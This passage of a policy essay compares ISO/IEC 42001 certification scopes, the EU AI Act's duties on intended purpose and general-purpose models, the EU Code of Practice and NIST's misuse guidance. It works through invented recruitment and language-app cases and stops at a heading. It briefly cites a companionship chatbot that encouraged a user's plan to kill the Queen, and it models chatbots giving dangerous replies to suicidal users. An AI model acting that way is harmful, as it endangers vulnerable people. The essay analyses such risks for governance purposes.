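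ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, goes further on misuse. It also has annexes on using it with each of the other two standards. According to ISO/IEC's abstract, it covers an AI system "and its foreseeable applications". The template in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) has separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses, and system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also has a heading for geographical area and languages. The makers of the language app would have to fill in that section, and might notice that their users are, by design, writing in a language they don't speak well. The heading for unintended uses is less helpful, because assessors have to think of those uses without any suggestions.

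### The case for letting each organisation answer for its own uses

Oracle, which sells cloud services, argues that companies need management systems because nobody can always guarantee an AI system's outputs in advance. This is a good argument, because a test result describes one version of a model on one day, while a working process continues after the model, the tools and the users have changed. When the recruitment agency connects its model to email, it knows about the change before anyone else does and can reassess the risks if the change is significant. Auditors also return after certification. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was certified in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings.

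Dividing the work this way could in principle solve the problem of the incomplete list. Expected harm is a sum over contexts of use, and no single company has to know every term. If every context falls within some organisation's scope, and each organisation assesses its own contexts well, their assessments together cover the whole sum.

Each organisation sets its own scope, and each auditor examines one organisation at a time. Under ISO/IEC 42001, no one is responsible for checking that these scopes leave no gaps between them.

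### What AI developers have had certified

CEPA's list of certificate holders includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Their certificates differ in scope, but each covers the company's own products or models.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives one of the widest scopes, covering the models and products the company offers to consumers and businesses "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". The quoted phrase also limits the scope, because what a customer builds with those models belongs to the customer's role. Consultants teach clients to write scopes this way. A sample scope in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* covers the system governing a fictional company's "role as an AI Service/Product Provider".

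Anthropic (2025) described its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It lists the certificate in a help article on its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and has a separate article for consumer products.

The cloud companies name particular services. Google's certificate covers its Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft has also obtained certification for Security Copilot and for the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's. AWS's certification initially covered four services, including Bedrock, which customers use to build on various companies' models.

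IBM's case shows the limits most clearly because its Granite language models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) reports more than 30 million downloads and a certification process that took under three months and found no non-conformities. Auditors can check how IBM trains, tests and documents the models, but not what people do with the downloaded copies, and IBM can't manage those uses either.

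All of these scopes are legitimate. IBM could hardly promise to manage how every hospital or bank uses Granite. A developer with a narrow scope must still consider its customers, because its impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse. But a scope limited to the developer's own role leaves others to manage most of the settings where harm might occur.

### Where one company's scope meets another's

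AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that a customer is "not automatically certified by association". Microsoft tells customers who want a certificate to hire an assessor for their own organisation and implementation of Copilot.

A customer can still lack the information it needs about the model. Clause 6.1.4 requires a developer to document its impact assessment, but only states that it "can" share the results, where appropriate, with interested parties that the developer itself defines. There may also be several companies between the developer and the customer. Snowflake, a data company, offers its customers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, and all three companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. If an insurer builds a claims tool on Snowflake, what OpenAI learned in testing has to pass through Microsoft and Snowflake to reach the insurer, and what the insurer learns in use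 has to travel back the same way.

Ziosi and colleagues report that the roles blur, that no standard method exists for listing dependencies, and that organisations have little guidance on where to draw boundaries when a system combines several vendors' components. They treat the lack of guidance on boundaries as a conflict with established risk management, but they class the neglect of foreseeable misuse as a failure of implementation. If they are right, stricter audits would help more with misuse than with boundaries, because an auditor can't enforce a method that doesn't exist. They also observe that ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI, built for particular tasks. Clause 6.1.1 fits that view, since it refers to "the domain and application context of an AI system", which suggests that each system has a single domain and context.

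Defenders of the standard can reply that it already contains what companies need. The supplier control lets the agency ask the developer for test results and choose another supplier if it gets none. The control on allocating responsibilities lets the two agree on who will watch for which problems. ISO/IEC 42005 has headings for the models used in a system and for how their makers developed them, so an assessor who can't get answers will at least leave a visible gap that needs explaining. Some governments and researchers also want companies to publish "AI bills of materials", which list a system's components.

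This is a good reply when a customer knows what it is using the model for and is large enough to insist on answers, but it does not help with a use that nobody has named. Supplier checks and impact assessments both start from a description of the system and its purpose, so if the description omits a use, neither company has a reason to ask about it.

### Two certificates and one unassessed use

Suppose both companies in the recruitment case have passed their audits and hold certificates. The developer's scope covers its roles as producer and provider of its chat model. The developer has assessed drafting, summarising, coding and customer service, as well as foreseeable misuse such as writing scam emails. The agency's scope covers its tool for writing job advertisements, which uses the same model. The agency has trained its staff, kept good records and checked whether the advertisements put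 off older applicants.

The recruiter then pastes two hundred CVs into the model and asks it to rank them. The developer's records don't cover ranking, because the developer considers how agencies use the model to be the agencies' responsibility. The agency's records cover only advertisements. Neither company lists the rejected applicants as interested parties.

The agency seems more at fault. It understands recruitment, and the control on intended use should have kept its recruiters to the documented purpose. But that control applies to systems within the scope, and the agency's scope covers only one tool. An auditor who heard about the ranking might have no formal ground for objecting. The recruiter could also sincerely say that the developer's documentation lists "summarising documents" and that a ranking is a kind of summary. The developer has less excuse than its scope suggests, since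 this use was easy to foresee.

A scope that covered all the agency's uses of AI in recruitment, rather than a single named tool, would have included the ranking. The auditor could then have asked for an impact assessment, and the agency would have needed to know whether the model ranks people fairly. The developer had never tested for that, so it could not have told the agency. The agency could still have run a simple test by submitting pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name and comparing where the model ranked them.

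## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and the separate duties for general-purpose models

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the recruitment agency could leave the ranking of CVs outside its scope and keep its certificate. The EU AI Act gives it no such choice, because a company's duties under the Act depend on what its systems are for. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it follows product-safety law, in which a manufacturer states a product's purpose and then shows that the product is safe for that purpose. General-purpose models fit this approach badly, so lawmakers wrote a second set of rules for them.

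### One fabric, two standards

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain intended purpose using the example of geotextile, a permeable synthetic fabric that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must follow the European standard EN 15382 if it sells geotextile for roads, and EN 13361 if it sells it for dams. The manufacturer therefore has to know what the fabric will be used for before it can know which tests the fabric must pass.

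A buyer's purpose matters in consumer law too. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised because the buyer wanted it for competitions that it was too tall to enter. Most buyers would have had no case over the same difference in height.

The approach suits geotextile because the fabric has a manageable number of uses. As Boine and Rolnick point out, a manufacturer can adapt its product to the requirements for each one.

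### How the 2021 proposal sorted AI systems

The European Commission carried this approach over to AI. Its April 2021 proposal listed eight areas in which AI could seriously affect people's safety or rights, including education, employment, policing and the courts. Within each area it named purposes, such as filtering job applications, marking exams or scoring credit. A system with one of these purposes was "high-risk", and its provider had to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The purpose also affected how strict they were. Boine and Rolnick note that a system for employment or immigration may need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

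OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose in this sense, ten months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick argue that the developer of such a model could not have met the high-risk requirements. It would have had to choose training data that suited the people affected by the system and reach a level of accuracy that suited the task. Both requirements depend on knowing the system's purpose before building it, but other people find purposes for a general-purpose model after its developer has built it.

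The developer's customers could not easily meet the requirements either. A school or local authority that used a general model for a high-risk purpose would have needed information about the model's training data, and probably the means to retrain it. Boine and Rolnick expected some customers to break the rules and others to avoid the models.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried three solutions in a year. In November 2021 it proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so that releasing one would trigger no duties. Anyone who put such a system to a high-risk use would become its provider. In May 2022 the Council instead proposed giving developers most of the high-risk duties if their general-purpose systems might serve high-risk uses, unless they explicitly excluded those uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected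 developers simply to add the exclusion. By November 2022 the Council had decided to leave the details to a later law. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council settled that text.

The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version would have required the provider of any "foundation model", a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. In the final Act, lawmakers kept a duty to assess risk only for the most capable models.

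### Purpose and misuse in Articles 3 and 9

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider sets it in instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and promotional statements. If a developer advertised its chat assistant to recruiters as a way to screen applicants, screening would therefore be an intended purpose, even if the manual mentioned only drafting and summarising.

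A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also estimate the risks under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any discovered after release. It must then reduce these risks in much the same order as in Guide 51.

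The provider must also test the system before release, against measures and thresholds that suit its intended purpose. In its 2021 draft, the Commission added that tests "do not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose", but lawmakers dropped that limit from the final Article 9.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list, and the provider must assess foreseeable misuse only if it is. If the stated purpose is not on the list, the provider has no duty under Article 9 to consider misuse, however easy it is to predict.

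### When a new purpose makes a new provider

Customers do not always use a system for the purpose its provider wrote down. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. The same applies if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

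The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company that takes over a system for a new use will need all of these.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This exception resembles the exclusion in the Council's draft of May 2022. Such a statement may deter careful customers from making the change, but a customer that overlooks it and makes the change takes on all the duties of a provider, without the right to the original provider's help.

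CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a customer uses it to screen CVs anyway. The customer could then become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

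Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model or other component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This provision contains no opt-out like the one for the original provider of a system. But a developer that sells API access to thousands of customers can make such an agreement only with those that tell it about their high-risk use.

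### What the provider of a model must do

Under the second set of rules, a company's duties depend on the model, not on its purpose. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

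Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must also give downstream providers separate documents that help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties. These documents describe the tasks the provider intends the model to perform and the kinds of system it can be part of. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

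In the invented case, the developer could adequately describe the intended tasks as "drafting, summarising, coding and customer service". It would not have to add what could go wrong when a customer used the model to summarise two hundred job applications.

A few providers have further duties because their models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, based on criteria that include how many businesses and people use it.

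Computation is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody knows how people will use the model. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. The Commission can change the threshold.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most providers follow the EU's Code of Practice on how to carry out the assessment.

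### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, before building a product on it. LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* reports that negotiators had assured European companies that the chapter on models would apply only to developers such as OpenAI and Mistral. But in the final technical meetings, they added a passage to the preamble that extends the chapter's duties to companies that modify models, in proportion to the modification.

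The passage did not explain how large a modification had to be to make a company the provider of the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the test the Commission later supplied in its guidelines. A company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original model's training. Its duties then cover only what it changed, so it can add to the existing documentation rather than start again.

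Suppose the developer in the invented case used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train its chat model. The makers of the language app would become providers of a modified model if they used more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations to retrain it. Fine-tuning it on recorded lessons with 10²¹ operations would use one two-thousandth of that limit. Writing instructions for the model or connecting it to other software involves no training.

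The test gives small companies certainty, and it would make little sense to demand a new account of the training data from everyone who adjusts a model. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. The app's makers could train the model on a small set of conversations to make it warmer and more reluctant to end a chat. Lonely learners might then rely on it more, even though the makers stayed far below the limit. The makers would still be providers of an AI system, with whatever duties follow from their app's purpose. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* stresses that the provider of a system and the provider of its model can be different companies, each with its own obligations.

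### Uses that nobody has to assess

The table shows the duties of a model's provider at each level of training, using the Commission's rough test for the lower limit.

| Operations used in training | Main duties | Required assessment of harm in use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Usually none under the rules for models | None |
| More than 10²³, up to 10²⁵ | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None |
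| More than 10²⁵ | The same, plus evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and security | Systemic risks only |

A provider in the middle row must tell others what its model can do but does not have to consider how they might use it. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, it is also exempt from most of the documentation requirements. The Parliament's 2023 draft would have required these providers to assess foreseeable risks. Under the final Act, whoever builds a system on the model must make that assessment, but only if the system is high-risk.

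The duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk also leave some harms uncovered. If fifty recruitment agencies rank applicants with the same model and all reject the same person, the harm affects fundamental rights and spreads at scale, as the definition of systemic risk requires. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and far older software could rank CVs unfairly. A provider could therefore reasonably conclude that this harm falls outside its assessment under Article 55.

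This division is practical because a small developer can't study every trade in which someone might use its model, and a duty to try could produce long documents that nobody reads. But it also means the law relies on the list in Annex III to identify the uses that need an assessment, and that list can omit a use just as a developer's own list can.

### The recruiter and the language app under the Act

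The agency counts as the provider of its ranking tool even though it doesn't sell the tool, because Article 3 treats a company's own use as putting a system into service. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. The exception for some preparatory tasks probably doesn't apply, even if the tool only prepares a decision for the recruiter. That exception never covers profiling, which means evaluating personal characteristics automatically, and ranking people by their suitability for a job is very likely profiling.

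If the agency had documented the tool as an aid for writing job advertisements, the result would probably be the same. Using it to rank applicants would change its purpose, and Article 25 would make the agency the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear if one recruiter does this for an afternoon against company policy. Article 25 refers to a deployer that changes the purpose, but it does not specify when an employee's act counts as the company's.

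Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency will have to assess the risk that the tool ranks people unfairly, so the test with paired CVs, now optional, would become necessary in practice. The agency will also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The developer will have to give the agency its documentation under Article 53 and sign a written agreement with it under Article 25, but neither will contain test results on ranking unless the developer runs such tests.

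The language app is not high-risk, because its purpose is conversation practice and the listed purposes in education concern matters such as admission, marking and the level of schooling a person can reach. Adults who practise Spanish at home do not change that purpose, but a college would if it used the app to decide which students could join a course. The college would then become the provider of a high-risk system, much as a builder who moves geotextile from a road to a dam needs the standard for dams.

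The app's makers therefore have no duty under Article 9 to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, although a learner turning to the app in a crisis is a clear example of foreseeable use outside its intended purpose. Since August 2026, they have had to make sure learners know they are talking to a machine. Consumer safety and liability laws may give them reasons to do more.

The definitions also create some odd incentives. If the makers marketed the app as a treatment for anxiety, it could become a medical device and then a high-risk system, but it stays outside both categories if they say nothing about mental health. Detecting distress from a learner's typed words would not count as "emotion recognition", because Article 3 limits that term to inferences from biometric data. Detecting it from the learner's voice might well count, and would make the app high-risk.

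### Later dates for systems, new powers over models

The agency does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for Annex III uses would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

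A provider that lawfully put a high-risk system into service before the Act's cut-off date can keep supplying the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. An agency with an older ranking tool could benefit from this, but it would have to consider what counts as a design change, since the developer may replace the model behind the tool several times a year.

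Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models has moved faster. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 (European Commission, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules, including by demanding information, evaluating models itself and restricting their sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

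The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened a channel through which downstream providers can report problems with a model's provider, such as missing documentation.

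The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

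The question about monitoring bears most directly on unforeseen uses. It went to companies that make the largest models, for which the Act requires a risk assessment. A company that makes a smaller model could get a letter about copyright without being asked what its customers do with the model.

National authorities will enforce most of the rules for systems. According to a briefing for the European Parliament cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the system and the model. It would therefore supervise the developer's own chat assistant, while national authorities would supervise the recruitment tool and the language app. If a national authority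 investigating the recruitment tool can't obtain the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access.

### Product law with a second set of rules

In 2023, before the negotiations ended, Boine and Rolnick wrote that adding general-purpose models to a law about end uses was like fitting "a square peg into a round hole". The comparison describes the Council's draft of May 2022 better than the final Act. That draft would have required developers to meet requirements for uses they didn't know about. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not depend on an intended purpose.

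Dividing the work this way is fairer than making either company answer for everything. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) examines how duties should fall along the value chain, starting from principles that include control and foreseeability. The developer controls the training and can foresee what its model will do across many tasks, while the agency controls the ranking and can foresee what happens to the applicants ranked lowest. Article 53 also requires the developer to share at least some of its knowledge with the agency. The division partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for judging safety in context, because the agency has to assess a real use with real applicants.

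Several of Boine and Rolnick's objections still apply. They argue that general-purpose systems can do harm outside the settings that lawmakers consider sensitive. They cite a man whose companionship chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen of England. They also worry about companies assessing their own models, because a company that reports high risks may have to release its model later than a rival that reports low ones. The Commission's new power to evaluate models should reduce the advantage of reporting low risks, if the Commission has enough staff to use that power.

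CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and AI agents is becoming harder to identify, and that companies may move a system into a high-risk area by repurposing it. For example, an agent that manages a recruiter's inbox might begin to sort applications because the recruiter asked it to "deal with these". Nobody would have written down a new purpose, and the recruiter's agency might not realise that its legal position had changed.

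On balance, the two sets of rules work well for CV ranking, where Annex III lists the use and a company close to that use must assess the risk. They work badly for the language app, and the Commission cannot easily correct this. Under Article 7, it can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and emotional support for adults is not one of them. To add an area, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, as they did in 2026 to ban systems that produce sexualised images of people without their consent.

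## Anticipating uses before release: the EU Code of Practice and NIST's misuse guidance

The Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act only within eight areas, but a developer assessing its own model can consider any use its staff think of. The staff won't think of every use, though supporters of assessment before release say this isn't necessary.

An engineer can design a road bridge without knowing which lorries will cross it, provided they know the heaviest lorry the law allows, how closely lorries follow one another and how strong the wind can get. A developer could likewise describe the classes of harm its model might cause, the software that companies will probably connect to it, and the skill and resources of people who might abuse it. The assessment would then cover a use nobody had named, as long as it fell within a class the developer had tested.

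In the sum over contexts, this means replacing thousands of separate contexts with a few dozen classes and estimating n, p and s for each class. The recruiter's ranking belongs to a class such as "sorting people", and the language app to "apps that people talk to every day". Both classes are easy to anticipate. Most new models also resemble older ones that people have used for years, so the developer has some experience to draw on.

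The argument's weakness is that cases within a class vary. A bridge that can carry the heaviest lorry can also carry a lighter one, but a model that responds well to most people in distress may still respond badly to someone who writes in clumsy Spanish. The argument therefore succeeds only if developers can find the hard cases in each class before users encounter them.

### From broad types of risk to scenarios

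The EU's Code of Practice applies this reasoning in the most detail. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, July 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers can adopt the Code and become signatories, or show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

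The chapter covers models rather than systems, but its preamble includes a principle of contextual assessment. Signatories recognise that they should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system around the model, other software it may become part of and the computing power available when it runs. All of these can change a model's effects, for example by weakening its safeguards. The principle partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that safety has no meaning without a context, although signatories have to predict that context.

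Under Measure 2.1, signatories start with five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues' examples include major accidents and risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and privacy. Each signatory then compiles its own list of risks from the five types, using general research, experience with similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

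The signatory then considers where each risk might come from. An appendix suggests fourteen capabilities, such as deceiving people or using tools, and ten tendencies ("propensities"), such as discriminatory bias. It also suggests thirteen other sources, including the level of human oversight, the number of users and use of the model for unsuitable tasks. Someone who read the appendix with the recruitment agency in mind would find most of what went wrong in that case listed in it.

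After this broad search comes a strict filter. The signatory keeps only risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, so it can drop any that are not specific to the most advanced models. Four risks stay on the list whatever the filter removes:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
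- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each remaining risk, the signatory develops scenarios of how it might lead to harm (Measure 2.2). Their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate", so a developer could argue that two or three are enough. A developer that needs ideas for scenarios could consult *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI that is, by its own account, not exhaustive.

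### Information, tests and estimates

Signatories also have to look for information that isn't tied to any one model (Measure 3.1). The suggested methods include web searches, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews, as well as surveys and consultations with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. Each signatory chooses which methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them. A large developer could interview twenty daily users of chat apps at very little cost, and some would probably mention confiding in the app.

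Under Measure 3.2, the signatory tests the model, partly through open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed set of questions. This is the part of the Code best suited to finding things that nobody thought to list. But testing the model's behaviour doesn't show what people outside the laboratory will use it for. For example, a tester might discover that the model will rank two hundred people when asked, without learning that recruiters are about to use it that way.

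Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to account for likely uses when they test a model. They must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could. They must also match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. That context includes integrations that the signatory plans or is considering, as well as those it knows companies already use with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model. For example, a developer that knows recruiters connect a rival's model to their email must include email in its tests, even if no customer has asked for it, unless it has reason to think its own customers won't do the same.

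The signatory then traces how the model could lead to the harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates the harm's probability and severity (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a number, a range or a description such as "unlikely, high impact". The signatory uses it, along with capability tiers, to decide whether the risk is acceptable, adding a safety margin based on factors such as the accuracy of similar past assessments.

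### A worked scenario

Suppose the developer in the invented case trains a successor to its chat model and signs the Code, without anyone on its staff having heard of the language app. Training the successor takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk.

The staff see public mental health among the examples and consider the risk to people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis. They could use the filter to drop it, because much older chatbots also responded badly to such people. But suppose they keep it, arguing that people confide in the newest models because these are so fluent and patient, which would tie the risk to advanced capabilities.

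In one scenario, a company builds an app that people talk to every day but doesn't mention distress in its instructions to the model. A user discloses thoughts of suicide, and the model's reply increases the danger. The scenario doesn't specify what the app is for.

The staff find such disclosures in incident reports. They also interview a crisis counsellor, who points out that people speaking a second language often describe distress indirectly or use the wrong word for it. The staff therefore split the scenario in two.

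Testers write instructions for several imaginary apps, such as a fitness coach and a recipe assistant, and run 800 simulated conversations. The user writes fluently in half of them and hesitantly in the other half. Clinicians judge the replies. Based on how older models were used, the staff expect 50 million conversations a year in apps of this kind, with a disclosure in one of every 10,000. That makes 5,000 disclosures a year, and the staff assume that one in ten comes from a hesitant writer.

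| | Fluent writers | Hesitant writers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disclosures per year | 4,500 | 500 |
| Dangerous replies in the test | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Expected dangerous replies per year | about 23 | 30 |

Hesitant writers make a tenth of the disclosures but receive more than half of the dangerous replies. The testers included hesitant messages because of the interview with the counsellor. If they had used only fluent messages, they would have applied the 0.5% rate to all 5,000 disclosures and predicted 25 dangerous replies instead of about 53.

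The total is uncertain because two failures in 400 conversations are compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 1.8%, so the figure for fluent writers could be from 3 to 80. More tests would narrow that range but would not show how often a dangerous reply leads to death or serious injury. If clinicians put this at between one in 100 and one in ten, the estimate is between about half a case and five cases a year. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how often dangerous replies cause such harm, which has little to do with the model.

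Even so, the exercise reveals a weakness that the developer can fix by training the model on indirect and clumsy descriptions of distress, then repeating the test. When the language app appears, its model will then be safer than it would have been, although the developer never thought of language lessons.

### Recording assumptions and breaking points

A signatory normally gives the AI Office a report on its model by the time of release. In the report, the signatory explains its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and integrate it into systems (Measure 7.3). The signatory also justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and lists the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).

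For the invented model, the developer might assume that companies connecting it to email will have a person approve each message. The corresponding condition would be that companies commonly let it send messages without approval. If many customers did this, as the recruitment agency did with its rejections, the condition would be met and the developer would have to update its report (Measure 7.6). The developer would also have to update the report if the model's use or integrations changed materially in ways that undermined the justification.

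These two duties are among the most useful in the Code for dealing with unknown uses, because an official can challenge a written assumption before release and check it afterwards. An ordinary risk assessment omits whatever its author didn't know, and a reader can't see what is missing.

However, a developer can list only the conditions it can imagine, and it relies on monitoring after release to notice when one is met. The company that knows best whether an assumption is true may never read that assumption, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the signatory publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The agency might have kept a person in charge of its rejections if it had known that the developer's safety case assumed it would.

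The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US civil-society group, raised a similar problem with NIST, noting that a developer's assessments and safeguards may not carry over to downstream applications. It wanted guidance on how developers should tell deployers about that uncertainty. A short list of assumptions in the model's documentation would help.

### NIST AI 800-1 starts from the attacker

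Signatories of the Code start from types of risk, while developers following the US guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, start from people who might want to cause harm. The second draft of that guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is voluntary. It covers deliberate harm to public safety or national security, such as attacks that use weapons or target computer networks, as well as sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

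Before training a model, the developer forecasts its abilities by studying similar models already in use, called "proxy models" (Practice 1.1). It then writes threat profiles (Practice 1.2). Each profile identifies an attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. For a criminal gang that wants to hold a hospital's computers to ransom, the tasks might be finding a flaw in the network, writing code to exploit it, spreading through the system, locking the files and collecting payment. A model might help a great deal with writing the code but very little with collecting payment. Government hackers could use the same flaw-finding ability differently, so they would need a separate profile.

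For each profile, the developer estimates likelihood and impact (Practice 1.3). It counts only the marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. It also considers how many such attackers exist, what they want, and what other obstacles they face. Before release, it tests the model on the relevant tasks, starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear (Practice 4.1).

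Threat profiles fit the argument about classes well, because attackers' motives and obstacles change more slowly than products do. A developer that can describe a gang's skills and the steps the gang must complete doesn't need to predict which hospital it will attack or what it will type.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that misuse of general-purpose models is hard to anticipate. It adds that developers may lack the expertise to imitate an attacker and that realistic imitations can be dangerous or unethical. It therefore recommends that developers record how uncertain their forecasts are and test more often during development if a forecast leaves open whether stronger safeguards are needed.

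A developer could follow all of this and still miss the recruiter and the learner, because neither intends harm. The draft excludes accidental harm and refers developers to NIST's other guidance for it.

NIST's misuse guidance, AI 800-1, appears never to have passed the draft stage. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 15 March 2025. When it presented its work on AI guidelines a year later, it listed 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1. Some of the text may appear elsewhere, since ExecutiveGov reports that NIST plans to use the draft in its guidance on securing AI systems.

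The institute has a new name and a narrower task. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Demonstrating a risk generally requires knowing what to test for, so this focus favours dangers that experts have already named. In November 2026 the center requested comments on a new draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the difference between what people can do with a model and without it.

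### The Berkeley profile looks beyond misuse

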